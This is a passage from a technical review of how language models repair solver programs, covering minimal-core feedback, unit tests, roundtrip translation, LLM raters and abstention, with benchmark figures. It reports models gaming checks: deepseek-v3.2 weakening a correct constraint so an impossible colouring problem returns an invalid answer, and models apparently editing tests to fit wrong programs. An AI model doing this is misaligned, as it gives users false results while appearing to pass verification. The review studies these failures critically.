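Dipankar Sarkar's workshop paper *From Errors to Proofs* (August 2026) compares a repair loop that returns a minimal core with one that returns only the solver's message. The benchmark has 77 problems in seven domains: graph colouring, knapsack packing, team assignment, seating, timetabling, duty scheduling and Latin squares. Fourteen of the problems have no solution. A separate program, written without a language model, supplies the correct verdicts.

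The model writes a clingo program in a fixed format. The facts contain the data, a choice rule assigns one value to each variable, and integrity constraints forbid the combinations that the problem rules out. When the program is unsatisfiable, the deletion method searches for a core among the integrity constraints and treats everything else as fixed. The method uses only the model's own program, so the core can't reveal the correct answer. Both loops allow up to three repairs.

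The first model was gemma4:31b, an open-weight model. The counts below come from Sarkar's percentages.

| Method | Correct, out of 77 | Accuracy | Invented solutions, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 57 | 74.0% | 3 |
| Chain-of-thought | 76 | 98.7% | 0 |
| clingo, no repair | 65 | 84.4% | 0 |
| clingo, plain messages | 68 | 88.3% | 0 |
| clingo, cores | 69 | 89.6% | 0 |

The two repair loops' scores differ by one problem, which Sarkar rightly treats as noise. Chain-of-thought prompting beat both, missing only a 90-node colouring problem that the loop with cores solved.

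All 12 failures without repair were scheduling problems. These require counting, since each day needs enough workers and each worker can take only a limited number of shifts. Cores helped the model fix four of the 12. In one roster for six workers and five days, the core contained the staffing requirement for the last day and the limits on the six workers. The model found that it had made the staffing requirement stricter than the text and corrected it in one round, without having to search the constraints for the other four days.

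Gemma's first programs solved 54 problems, and the other 23 programs entered the repair loop. By subtraction, 11 of those 23 already had the right verdict because their problems had no solution, so they needed no repair.

The second model, deepseek-v3.2, invented solutions to 11 of the 14 impossible problems when it received plain messages, but to only one when it received cores. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001 by Fisher's exact test). When deepseek-v3.2 answered directly, without clingo, it invented none, so the plain repair loop caused the problem.

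### Four nodes and three colours

Sarkar prints one of deepseek-v3.2's failures. The problem is to colour four nodes with three colours so that no two adjacent nodes share a colour. Every node is adjacent to every other, so each needs its own colour and three aren't enough.

A correct program needs one choice rule and one constraint, besides the facts. The constraint below is the one in Sarkar's example, and the choice rule is a typical way to write the other half:

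```
1 { assign(N,C) : color(C) } 1 :- node(N).
:- assign(X,C), assign(Y,C), border(X,Y).
```

The first line gives each node exactly one colour. The second prevents adjacent nodes X and Y from both having colour C. clingo correctly finds no solution.

In the plain loop, the model received the message "clingo found no answer set (unsatisfiable)". It weakened the colouring constraint until the program ran, and the system returned this colouring:

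| Node | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | c3 | c2 | c1 | c1 |

Five of the six adjacent pairs have different colours, but n3 and n4 are adjacent and both have colour c1. Clingo correctly solved the program, which no longer contained the full rule that adjacent nodes must have different colours.

In the other loop, the message gave the colouring constraint as the minimal conflicting set. The model judged that the constraint matched the problem and did not change it in any round. After using all three repairs, the system correctly reported that the problem had no solution. It could have avoided the later calls by stopping after the first reply that left the constraint unchanged.

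### What caused the difference

The message with the core also included an instruction to leave the constraint unchanged if the problem was "genuinely infeasible". The plain message didn't include that possibility, and a model in a repair loop will naturally respond to an error message by making changes. Sarkar attributes the whole difference in results to the core, but the extra instruction could account for much of it.

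The colouring example makes this more plausible. In a program with only one constraint, a core consisting of that constraint gives no information about where the conflict lies, and the model could already see the constraint in its own program. Only the explicit option to change nothing was new. A third loop, with the plain message and the same instruction but no core, would separate the two effects. It would take little compute, and anyone with an existing repair loop could add the instruction to the prompt.

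*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) provides better evidence that specific feedback helps. In its experiment, a language model answered questions about what a machine must do in a given situation, and an SMT solver checked the answers against formal requirements. Only the feedback on rejected answers varied.

| Feedback | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
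| The answer is wrong | 58.5% |
| The violated requirements | 80.0% |
| The violated requirements and a concrete counterexample | 98.5% |

Listing the violated requirements, the closest equivalent to an unsatisfiable core, added more than 21 points over a bare rejection. But a rejection in that experiment always meant that the answer was wrong, so leaving the answer unchanged was never correct. An unsatisfiable program also has no solutions, so it can't supply this kind of counterexample.

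Sarkar's sample is also small. With 14 impossible problems, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of invented solutions is roughly 49% to 95% with plain messages and near zero to 34% with cores. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference on these problems is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The effect appeared in only one of the two models. Sarkar describes deepseek-v3.2 as the weaker one, although it invented fewer solutions than gemma4:31b when both answered directly. It is hard to predict from these results which other models would benefit.

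The texts came from templates, stated every constraint explicitly, and gave the model the variables and their permitted values. A real request for a duty roster would be less complete, so the model could introduce more contradictions by mistranslating it, and would find it harder to judge whether a constraint in the core matches the text.

Sarkar's claim that no pipeline setting ever invents a solution to an impossible problem holds for gemma4:31b but not for deepseek-v3.2. In his own results, one loop with deepseek-v3.2 invented 11 solutions and the other invented one. He reasons that clingo either finds an answer or proves that there is none, but the proof applies only to the program clingo was given, and the model can change that program between rounds.

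In 2025, VERUS-LM used minimal cores as feedback for repairing a model's formalization, although Sarkar also says that, to his knowledge, nobody had done this before. Two systems from earlier in 2026 come close. Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2026), in *OptiRepair*, gave language models minimal conflicting sets to help them repair faulty supply-chain models, though a script had planted the faults. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2026) uses such sets when a drone can't carry out its instructions. The new part of Sarkar's work is the direct comparison of minimal cores with plain messages on problems that really have no solution.

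When the request itself turns out to be impossible, the drone system has the language model choose whether to relax the condition or the timing of each conflicting requirement. The solver then finds the smallest change that works without altering any safety constraint, so the model can't drop a safety rule to make the route possible.

### When the core points to the wrong place

A core lists constraints that conflict, but the mistake may lie elsewhere. Sarkar's method looks only at integrity constraints, so it can't include a wrong fact or a wrong choice rule in the core. Suppose the colouring problem allowed four colours and the model listed only three. The core would again consist of the colouring constraint, which is correct. A model that follows the message would either change a correct constraint or report a solvable problem as impossible. VERUS-LM's cores are safer in this respect because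 they can include assigned values, such as Ann's age.

Ao and colleagues tested how well language models use cores in larger programs. They started with working supply-chain models, typically with 60 to 350 constraints, and planted one of ten kinds of error in each. A language model could then ask the solver for a minimal conflicting set, change or delete constraints, and try again, for up to 20 steps. On average, the 22 general-purpose models tested made the program solvable 27.6% of the time. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 53.9% of the time.

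Success depended heavily on which constraints the core contained. When an error forced a stock level to an impossible value, the core contained the faulty constraint itself, and top models fully repaired 63–77% of cases. Another kind of error inflated the demand that one stage of the chain passed to the next. The conflict then appeared in many constraints, including correct capacity limits, and the same models repaired between 0 and 7% of cases. Two small models that Ao and colleagues trained on this task made 97.2% of the programs solvable, so the information was usually sufficient for a model that had learned to use it.

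Some repairs made the program solvable but the resulting plan unrealistic. If the core contains a capacity limit, raising the limit ends the conflict, but the plan may then require a warehouse to handle ten times what it physically can. Ao and colleagues report that about one in four repairs failed a set of checks based on inventory theory. Excluding three models that failed mostly because they didn't follow the required output format, the average failure rate is about 13%.

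Every faulty program in that benchmark had a correct version with a solution, so the models never faced an impossible problem. Deleting a conflicting constraint could be the wrong repair, but it could not produce an answer to a problem that has none. Sarkar's 14 impossible problems are a small sample, but they test for this risk, which the much larger benchmark does not.

### Why a missing constraint escapes

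Each constraint can only exclude solutions. Write S(C) for the set of solutions that a set of constraints C allows. If the model leaves some of them out and writes only a subset C′, then

S(C) ⊆ S(C′)

Leaving out a constraint keeps every solution to the original problem and may allow others. If the problem has a solution, the omission therefore can't make the program unsatisfiable. Without a contradiction, there is no core to extract and the repair loop doesn't start. The same is true of integrity constraints in clingo, although other kinds of clingo rules can behave differently.

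Take the golf puzzle again, with Dan correctly in second place but "Eve finished above Amy" left out:

```
Dan == 2
Dan < Eve
Amy < Eli
```

The solver might return the order Amy, Dan, Eve, Eli, Rob. This order meets all three constraints but places Amy above Eve, which the puzzle rules out. The solver also reports no contradiction when a constraint is wrong but still leaves some solutions, as happened with the reversed sign in GPT-4's golf program.

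Leaving out a constraint can make an impossible problem look solvable. If the first colouring program had omitted one of the six adjacent pairs, clingo would have returned a colouring at once, and neither kind of feedback would have prompted a repair.

Deleting a constraint during repair has the same effect, because the loop stops once the program runs. A core makes a bad deletion less likely by showing the model which constraints it is about to delete, but it does not detect a bad deletion that has already happened.

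Missing and misread constraints are common in practice. On three benchmarks of optimization problems, Xie found that most of ORPilot's failures were programs that ran but returned a wrong optimum. These programs never entered the repair loop, even though the loop also reacts to unsatisfiable programs.

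## Checking meaning during repair

A repair loop can catch a program that runs but is wrong only by comparing it with something else. The best standard would be a correct formalization of the same question, but a system that already had one wouldn't need to generate another. Published systems instead use substitutes such as the wording of the question, a set of tests, or a translation of the program back into English. In most of these systems, a language model makes the comparison. It is often the same model that wrote the program, so it may misread the question the same way both times.

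### With a correct formalization to compare

McGinness and Baumgartner (2024), in *Automated Theorem Provers Help Improve Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested the ideal case, in which a correct translation is available to check against. They wrote a grammar by hand that translates the simple English of the PrOntoQA dataset into logic without errors. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro translated the same questions, and a theorem prover checked whether each line of each model's program followed from the grammar's version. When a line didn't follow, their algorithm, SEDAC, tried small changes, such as reversing the rule or negating its conclusion, and kept a change only if the new line followed.

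One of their examples contains the deliberately odd sentence "Each integer is not fruity":

```
Reference:   ∀x (Integer(x) → ¬Fruity(x))
Model:       ∀x (Fruity(x) → Integer(x))
Correction:  ∀x (Fruity(x) → ¬Integer(x))
```

SEDAC generated four variants of the model's line, and only this correction followed from the reference. The correction and the reference mean the same thing, because if no integer is fruity, then nothing fruity is an integer.

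The table gives accuracy in percent, with one worked example in the translation prompt.

| Correction | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 94 | 67 |
| Syntax | 83 | 95 | 74 |
| Syntax and word forms | 87 | 98.3 | 77 |
| Comparison with the reference | 98 | 99.5 | 96 |

A script can correct word forms without access to the correct formalization, for example by changing "cats" to "cat" so that two lines use the same predicate. For GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro, most of the remaining errors disappeared only when SEDAC could compare each line with the correct formalization.

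SEDAC checks whether each line of the program is justified, but not whether any necessary lines are missing. A missing rule does more harm if the solver treats whatever it can't prove as false. Such a solver may conclude that Tom is not a cat only because the rule that makes him one is missing. On the 440 questions that the models had first answered wrongly, full correction led to the right answer 89% of the time with an open-world solver, which doesn't treat unproven statements as false, and 83% with a solver that does.

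These results are an upper limit for other systems. The grammar translates every PrOntoQA question correctly, so nobody would need a language model for that dataset. It also fails if the wording differs even slightly. McGinness and Baumgartner acknowledge that most real applications would have no such reference.

### Keeping the better of two versions

Logic-LM++, which Kirtania and colleagues built on Logic-LM, includes the problem statement and the question in its rewrite prompt. It leaves out Logic-LM's worked corrections, which they found distracting. After each rewrite, the model compares the old and new formalizations with the problem. If the model finds no improvement in meaning, the system returns to the old version.

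If a rewrite of the Rose question drops the "not", as in the earlier example, the model can detect the change, and the system then restores the earlier draft and tries again. But the model chooses only between two versions, so the comparison won't remove a mistake that both contain.

Kirtania and colleagues report that Logic-LM++ raised GPT-4's overall accuracy from 78.92% to 84.80% on FOLIO and from 43.04% to 46.32% on AR-LSAT, but left it at 79.66% on ProofWriter. The lower figures match Logic-LM's scores without repair, so this comparison doesn't show how much Logic-LM++ improves on Logic-LM's repair loop. Subtracting the estimated gains from that loop leaves an improvement of close to 6 points on FOLIO, but reduces the improvement on AR-LSAT from 3.3 points to about 2.

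Kirtania and colleagues also report executable rates and execution accuracies with and without the comparison step. The next table compares the GPT-4 results with those from both stages of Logic-LM. The last column is the product of the two rates, and all figures are percentages.

| Dataset and system | Executable rate | Execution accuracy | Right through the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO, Logic-LM before repair | 79.9 | 80.4 | 64.2 |
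| FOLIO, Logic-LM after repair | 85.8 | 79.9 | 68.6 |
| FOLIO, Logic-LM++ | 86.7 | 85.8 | 74.4 |
| AR-LSAT, Logic-LM before repair | 32.6 | 60.0 | 19.6 |
| AR-LSAT, Logic-LM after repair | 39.8 | 58.8 | 23.4 |
| AR-LSAT, Logic-LM++ | 32.0 | 66.2 | 21.2 |

For AR-LSAT, the figures Kirtania and colleagues give for GPT-4 without the comparison step are Logic-LM's figures before repair. Compared with Logic-LM after repair, Logic-LM++ has higher execution accuracy but answers fewer of the 231 questions correctly through the solver, about 49 rather than 54. A strict comparison step could cause this, because rejecting a rewrite leaves the system with a draft that doesn't run.

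The FOLIO figures are better, but selecting among repairs can't explain all of the gain. Before repair, 163 of GPT-4's programs ran and 131 were right. Logic-LM++ got 177 to run. If it started from the same drafts and changed only those that failed, it repaired 14 programs, so at most 145 could be right. The reported rates imply that about 152 were. Either the loop also revised programs that already ran, or the first drafts were different. Different drafts would also explain why Logic-LM++'s executable rate on AR-LSAT was slightly below Logic-LM's rate before repair.

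The figures without the comparison step all match Logic-LM's published ones, so the effect of the comparison can't be separated from that of the new prompt. With GPT-3.5, overall accuracy changed by less than 2 points on each dataset. Kirtania and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 58.83% on ProofWriter, but this contradicts their executable rate and execution accuracy, which imply that the solver alone answered about 74% of the questions correctly.

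They also don't report how often the model picked the right version. They cite other studies in which language models agreed well with human judges, but those studies don't show that GPT-4 can compare two logical formulas it wrote.

### Tests that the model writes

*LLM-ARC* (Kalyanpur, Saravanakumar and colleagues, 2024) used unit tests to check the meaning of clingo programs. GPT-4 Turbo writes each program together with its tests, about 3.5 per question on average. Each test may add facts and specifies what should follow, what should not follow, or that a contradiction should result.

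For the rule that no young person teaches, a test could look like this:

```
Rule:   -teaches(X) :- young(X).
Test:   add young(ann) and teaches(ann); expect a contradiction
```

If a repair drops the minus sign, the rule makes every young person a teacher. Adding the two facts then causes no contradiction, so the test fails even though the program runs. The system reports the failure to the model with an explanation built from a minimal set of conflicting rules. The model may then change the program or the test.

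The test can't catch a misreading if the program contains the same one. A model that reads the sentence as "all young people teach" would write a test that adds young(ann) and expects teaches(ann), and the wrong rule would pass. Kalyanpur and colleagues acknowledge that tests may not capture the intended meaning and that a program can pass for the wrong reason.

They tested five versions on FOLIO, each with up to four rounds of correction. The percentages fit a total of 197 questions, slightly fewer than the full validation set, so the counts below are calculated from that total.

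| Version | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 examples in the prompt, no tests | 147 | 74.62% |
| 8 examples, with tests | 160 | 81.22% |
| 20 examples, no tests | 164 | 83.25% |
| 20 examples, with tests | 169 | 85.79% |
| Trained model, with tests | 174 | 88.32% |

Adding tests produced 13 more right answers when the prompt had eight examples, but only 5 more when it had twenty. Adding more examples helped more than adding tests. Kalyanpur and colleagues also ran the eight-example system with tests on FOLIO's training questions, collected 918 samples of its work from cases where the final answer was right, and used them to train another version. The trained version answered another 5 questions correctly, but training may not account for all 5, because this version also used GPT-4 instead of GPT-4 Turbo and had no examples in its prompt.

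The comparison with Logic-LM's 78.9% is only approximate, because Logic-LM used an earlier version of FOLIO. The result is still surprising, because Beiser and colleagues had excluded logic programs from their FOLIO tests as unsuitable. Kalyanpur and colleagues avoided part of the problem by using a separate small grammar for the conclusions. Many of their remaining errors come from the same limitation, for example when a premise asserts that some unnamed person exists.

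The results by round for the version with eight examples show how reliably the tests measure meaning.

| Rounds of correction | Programs that passed all their tests | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.0% | 77.2% |
| 1 | 75.6% | 80.2% |
| 2 | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 86.3% | 81.2% |

In the last two rounds, the number of programs that passed all their tests rose by ten, but the number of correct answers didn't change. The model may have changed tests to fit wrong programs, or changed programs to pass wrong tests.

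This version scored 77.2% before any correction, more than the version without tests scored after all its rounds. Some of the benefit therefore comes from having the model write tests, perhaps because doing so involves working out what each rule implies. The later rounds also repaired about 19 programs that hadn't compiled, so the scores don't isolate the effect of feedback from failed tests.

The quality of the tests matters a great deal, because a bad test can push the model to change a correct program. Kalyanpur and colleagues' prompt includes guidelines for testing each kind of statement. Without these guidelines, the version with twenty examples scored 80.2%, 3 points lower than with no tests at all. Kalyanpur and colleagues checked by hand the categories of statements on which they based the guidelines, but they don't report checking the tests this way.

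### Translating the program back into English

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, have a solver make the comparison. Their system formalizes a legal rule, translates the formula back into English without access to the original, and formalizes that English again. The solver Z3 then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. The premise about young people could produce the following:

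```
Original:         No young person teaches.
First formula:    ∀x (Young(x) → ¬Teaches(x))
Back in English:  Nobody who teaches is young.
Second formula:   ∀x (Teaches(x) → ¬Young(x))
```

Z3 looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. None exists here, so the formulas are equivalent although they look different. The check works only if both formulas use the same predicates, so the prompt contains a fixed vocabulary for each area of law.

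If the formulas differ, the system prompts a language model to find the earliest step that changed the meaning, giving it the original, both formulas and the English in between. The model compares the original with the first formula, then that formula with the English, then the English with the second formula. The system puts the model's explanation into a repair prompt for the faulty step and repeats all later steps, allowing up to three repairs.

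Amrollahi and colleagues tested this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 never produced a usable formula for one of the wildlife rules. They compared the method with repairing a random step and with starting over from the original text. The table gives the percentage of rules that ended with two equivalent formulas.

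| Rules and model | No repair | Random step | Start again | Diagnosed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7 | 66.7 | 64.7 | 85.3 |
| Traffic, GPT | 61.3 | 78.7 | 84.7 | 82.7 |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3 | 77.9 | 81.8 | 85.7 |
| Wildlife, GPT | 67.1 | 77.6 | 85.5 | 78.9 |

Diagnosis helped Claude most on the traffic rules, where it needed about 7 model calls per successful repair, compared with 20 for starting again. On the wildlife rules, its small lead over starting again disappeared when Amrollahi and colleagues repeated the experiment.

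GPT-5.2 diagnosed faults poorly. It placed the fault in the first of the three steps in 83% of its traffic diagnoses and 97% of its wildlife diagnoses, largely because it was prompted to check the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When it was prompted to consider all three steps together, these shares fell to 9% and 16%. With Claude diagnosing the faults and GPT-5.2 still writing and repairing the formulas, 90.7% of the traffic rules and 94.7% of the wildlife rules passed.

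But a rule can pass with the wrong meaning. Suppose the model misreads the premise at the start:

```
Original:         No young person teaches.
First formula:    ∀x (Young(x) → Teaches(x))
Back in English:  All young people teach.
Second formula:   ∀x (Young(x) → Teaches(x))
```

Z3 correctly finds the formulas equivalent, and the error passes because the later steps contain no mistakes. If the model always translated formulas into English and back perfectly, every rule would pass, however wrong its first formula. The check catches an error in the first formula only when a later step departs from that formula, for instance because the model reads an odd back-translation as the more sensible rule. Amrollahi and colleagues give the example of a condition missing from both formulas, and treat equivalence as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful translation.

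A rule with a faithful first formula can also fail the check because of a mistake in a later step. Repairing that mistake lets the rule pass without changing the first formula, which is the one a user would keep. When Claude diagnosed its own translations, it blamed the first formula in only 25% of traffic diagnoses and 32% of wildlife diagnoses, so most of its repairs corrected material that the check had produced.

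Amrollahi and colleagues separately checked whether the rules kept their meaning. They used a small language model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, to compare each original rule with its back-translation. They counted a rule as drifted if the model judged the two texts contradictory or unrelated. The following counts combine their results for traffic and wildlife.

| Translator | Diagnostician | Rules that passed, before → after repair | Rules that drifted, before → after repair |
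|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 227 rules | Claude | 115 → 194 | 40 → 36 |
| GPT, 226 rules | GPT | 143 → 184 | 46 → 44 |
| GPT, 226 rules | Claude | 143 → 208 | 46 → 39 |

Repair made many more rules pass, but the number that drifted hardly fell. The drift measure is noisy, especially on legal text, so it could miss real improvements. Still, the higher pass rate is weak evidence that the formulas got better.

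A failed check is a modest warning sign. Before any repair, 24% of the rules that failed had drifted, compared with 15% of those that passed. In a very small human check, one of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formulas without seeing Z3's verdicts, and found 13 of the 14 passing formulas and 8 of the 11 failing ones faithful. The other four each had one detail wrong. The difference between the passing and failing formulas could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.29 by Fisher's exact test), and most of the failing formulas needed no repair. The researcher also agreed with the automatic diagnosis in 7 of the 11 failures.

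### Scoring each draft against the text

*Sage*, which translates competition problems into Lean, has a language model rate each draft directly against the original text. The model checks for missing, wrong and added conditions, judges the overall meaning, and scores code quality. The loop succeeds only when the draft compiles and reaches the required score on all seven of the model's scales.

Otherwise, the model receives Lean's error messages and the rater's criticisms and proposed correction. The system compiles the proposed correction first, so the model also receives the result. The prompt instructs the model to put meaning ahead of compilation, unlike an error-driven loop, which puts compilation first. The model may keep a faithful draft that doesn't compile yet and fix the syntax later, but it must not keep one that compiles with the wrong meaning.

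*Sage* compares no feedback, compiler messages alone and combined feedback on 300 problems. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, both translates and rates, for up to five rounds. Gemma4-31B, which is not part of this loop, judges each final statement four times and must approve it all four times. In one setting, the translator also receives a written solution to the problem. All figures are percentages.

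| Setting and feedback | Compiles | Compiles and Gemma approves | Compiles and Qwen approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| With solution, none | 68.0 | 52.7 | 54.7 |
| With solution, compiler only | 95.0 | 75.0 | 74.7 |
| With solution, combined | 96.0 | 77.3 | 93.7 |
| Without solution, none | 62.0 | 29.7 | – |
| Without solution, compiler only | 95.7 | 42.7 | – |
| Without solution, combined | 94.7 | 50.3 | – |

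With a solution available, compiler messages raised Gemma's approval rate by more than 22 points. The rater's criticisms added only 2.3 points, or about seven problems out of 300, a difference well within what chance could produce. Changing the translator had a larger effect. With combined feedback and the newer Qwen3.8-27B, 85.7% of the statements compiled and received Gemma's approval.

Without a solution, combined feedback added 7.6 points over compiler messages alone, or about 23 problems. These problems are harder to state in Lean because most ask for a value, while a theorem has to make a claim. For "Find x such that x + 5 = 0", *Sage* would state that such an x exists, without giving its value. Gemma often rejected such statements. An analysis of its explanations found that the missing answer was a reason in 76.8% of its rejections of *Sage*'s drafts. Gemma's prompt contains examples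 that favour explicit answers, so its approval rates in this setting are probably too low. The gain from combined feedback is less affected, since both versions were meant to leave the answer open.

Gemma's preference also raises the score of a system that guesses answers. A single-prompt version with combined feedback scored 55.3% without solutions, 5 points higher than *Sage*, but 70.9% of its statements contained a specific answer that the problem had left open. A statement with a wrong guess is usually false and so can't be proved.

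The rater has been validated more than the other checks. Three people who know Lean judged 45 drafts, most chosen because they were deceptive, and the rater agreed with their majority verdict on 71.1%. It also matched 85.7% and 88.8% of the existing labels on two public sets of translations. Always choosing the more common label would have matched 66.4% and 69.6%.

### Retrying until the checker approves

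The most important property of a checker is how often it accepts a wrong program. Suppose a translator misreads 10% of sentences. If a checker also misreads 10%, and its mistakes are unrelated to the translator's, it will misread about a tenth of the sentences the translator got wrong, so it could accept wrong programs for about 1% of all sentences. If it misreads exactly the same sentences as the translator, it could accept wrong programs for all 10%. Both checkers have the same error rate, so testing a checker by itself doesn't show how well it will work with a particular translator.

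In Logic-LM++, GPT-4 compares its own rewrites. In LLM-ARC, the same model writes the program and its tests, and in *Sage*, Qwen rates its own translations. The roundtrip system uses Z3, which is independent of the model, but the two formulas it compares usually come from the same model. None of these papers reports how often the translator and checker make the same mistake.

Amrollahi and colleagues came closest to testing independence when they used Claude to diagnose GPT-5.2's translations. This changed the diagnosing model but not the equivalence check, and much of the improvement probably came from avoiding GPT-5.2's tendency to attribute errors to the first step. A direct test would replace Qwen in *Sage* with a rater from another developer, keep the same translator, and have people judge the final statements without knowing which rater had approved them.

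A repair loop makes a checker's mistakes more harmful, because it keeps producing drafts until one gets through. The published results for *Sage*'s rater imply that it accepted about 8% of the wrong translations in one public set and 25% in the other. Suppose a model can't formalize a particular problem and writes five different wrong drafts. If the rater's verdicts on them are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is

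1 − (1 − 0.08)⁵ ≈ 34%

or, with the higher rate,

1 − (1 − 0.25)⁵ ≈ 76%

Successive drafts usually resemble each other, so the verdicts aren't independent and the true chance is probably lower. But the model also revises each draft to answer the rater's criticisms, which could push the drafts towards whatever the rater wrongly accepts.

*Sage*'s results with solutions fit this pattern. When the loop used only compiler messages, Qwen approved 74.7% of statements and Gemma 75.0%. When the loop also used Qwen's ratings, Qwen's approval rate rose to 93.7% but Gemma's only to 77.3%. Gemma therefore rejected at least 17% of the statements that Qwen approved. Some of those rejections are probably mistakes, since a single vote against a statement is enough to reject it. Even so, Qwen's approval rate became a poor measure of quality once the loop used Qwen's ratings to decide when to stop. Anyone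 who builds such a loop needs a second judge that takes no part in the repairs, and some human checks of the statements that both judges approve.

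## Abstaining or sampling again instead of repairing

SatLM and LINC, both from 2023, never rewrite a formalization. SatLM has the model write one, runs it on Z3 and gives no answer if Z3 finds a fault. LINC takes a majority vote among ten separate translations. SatLM lists its single round among its limitations and suggests prompting the model again when the model's constraints are contradictory or ambiguous, but leaves that to future work.

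### When SatLM gives no answer

SatLM withholds its answer if Z3 reports an error or runs out of time, if the constraints contradict each other, or if they allow more than one answer. Ye and colleagues print examples from GSM, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, with programs that Codex wrote. One problem describes a rectangle 42 inches wide with an area of 1638 square inches, and asks how many such rectangles would reach a length of 390 inches. Codex used one name for two different lengths (simplified here):

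```
length = 390
length = 1638 / 42
```

The second line makes the length 39, so Z3 finds a contradiction and SatLM abstains. In Python, the second line would overwrite the first, and Codex's program would print 0.93 instead of the correct answer, 10.

In another problem, three numbers add up to 500, the first is 200, and the second is twice the third. Codex defined a total but never set it to 500. Any third number then fits, so the answer is ambiguous and SatLM abstains.

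Some misreadings produce neither signal. In a third problem, Martin rings a small bell "4 times more than 1/3 as often" as a big one, and rings them 52 times in total. Codex multiplied by 4 instead of adding 4. The resulting equations have exactly one solution, in which the big bell rings about 22.3 times, so SatLM returned that instead of the correct answer, 36. If the program had also required each bell to ring a whole number of times, Z3 would have found a contradiction. Adding obvious background facts can therefore make more misreadings detectable.

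The table compares SatLM with Python programs, both written by Codex. GSM-SYS contains 547 GSM problems whose written solutions mostly use systems of equations. CLUTRR contains short stories about families, with questions about how two people are related. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and method | Answered | Right | Wrong | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-SYS, Python | 95.8 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 45.2 |
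| GSM-SYS, SatLM | 90.0 | 69.4 | 20.6 | 77.1 |
| GSM, Python | 98.4 | 72.7 | 25.7 | 73.8 |
| GSM, SatLM | 93.0 | 71.8 | 21.2 | 77.2 |
| CLUTRR, Python | 79.9 | 58.9 | 21.0 | 73.7 |
| CLUTRR, SatLM | 76.0 | 68.3 | 7.7 | 89.9 |

Abstention explains only a small part of SatLM's lead on GSM-SYS. SatLM was right on 69.4% of all questions, far ahead of Python, even when the 10% it left unanswered are counted as wrong. On GSM, abstention explains the whole lead. Python gave slightly more right answers, and SatLM was more accurate on the questions it answered only because it withheld more of its wrong answers.

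Z3's signals missed most of the bad programs on arithmetic. SatLM failed to answer 30.6% of the GSM-SYS questions correctly, and it withheld an answer on only a third of those. The share was a quarter on GSM but about three-quarters on CLUTRR. A wrong equation usually still has a solution, while a misread family relationship often contradicts the others in the story, which probably explains the difference. In one story, for example, Codex described Gloria as the daughter in a pair with her brother.

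### What an abstention is worth

Ye and colleagues didn't try repair, but suppose a repair loop had answered all the withheld GSM-SYS questions and got half of them right. The share of questions answered correctly would rise from 69.4% to 74.4%, and the share answered wrongly from 20.6% to 25.6%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Count a right answer as 1, no answer as 0 and a wrong answer as −c. An answer that has a probability p of being right is then worth, on average,

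p − c(1 − p)

This is better than no answer when

p > c / (1 + c)

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Accuracy a repaired answer needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% |
| 0.5 | above 33% |
| 1 | above 50% |
| 3 | above 75% |
| 9 | above 90% |

In the hypothetical case, repair is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is smaller than the reward for a right one. SatLM's ordinary GSM-SYS answers, which are 77.1% accurate, are worth using until the penalty reaches about 3.4 times the reward. If the penalty is between 1 and 3.4 times the reward, the best policy is to keep the ordinary answers and withhold the rest. Above 3.4 times, a user would do better without any of SatLM's answers.

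Most accuracy figures in this literature score a wrong answer the same as a missing one. Under that scoring, any repair or fallback that is ever right raises a system's score, and abstaining can only lower it. If wrong answers carry a penalty, a repair has to be right often enough to make up for its errors. GPT-4's repaired programs in Logic-LM were right an estimated 73% of the time on FOLIO, so using their answers is better than abstaining if the penalty is less than about 2.7 times what a right answer gains. On AR-LSAT they were right only about 53% of the time, which lowers that limit to 1.1. For VERUS-LM's contradiction repair on AR-LSAT, at an estimated 26%, the limit is about a third.

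A system can also return the repaired answer with a note that the first draft failed, and why. The note warns users that the answer may be wrong, and they can decide whether to rely on it based on how serious a mistake would be for them. This requires no extra model calls, only a record of which answers came from repaired programs and an estimate of how often such answers are right.

### LINC's ten translations

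LINC samples its ten translations with enough randomness that they usually differ. If two verdicts tie, LINC picks the one that appeared first. If Prover9 rejects all ten translations, LINC returns an error, which counts as a wrong answer.

Olausson and colleagues report that about 2% of GPT-4's FOLIO questions ended in an error. If rejections were independent, even StarCoder+, whose 38% rejection rate was the highest of LINC's three models, would have all ten translations rejected on only about one question in 16,000. On two of the questions they examined, every translation used some name with inconsistent numbers of arguments. On such questions the model repeats its mistake, and an error message would give it information that sampling again doesn't.

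LINC beat chain-of-thought prompting on FOLIO with the two weaker models, scoring 56.0% against 41.8% with StarCoder+ and 62.6% against 54.9% with GPT-3.5. With GPT-4 it scored 72.5% against 75.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58). On ProofWriter, whose sentences are short and regular, LINC scored 98.3% with GPT-4, 26 points above chain-of-thought prompting.

Olausson and colleagues describe two main kinds of semantic error. The model may leave out background that the text takes for granted, as in the *Walden* question. It may also choose predicates that lose information the text does state. GPT-3.5 translated two premises about squares like this:

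```
All squares have four sides:        ∀x (Square(x) → FourSides(x))
All four-sided things are shapes:   ∀x (FourSided(x) → Shape(x))
```

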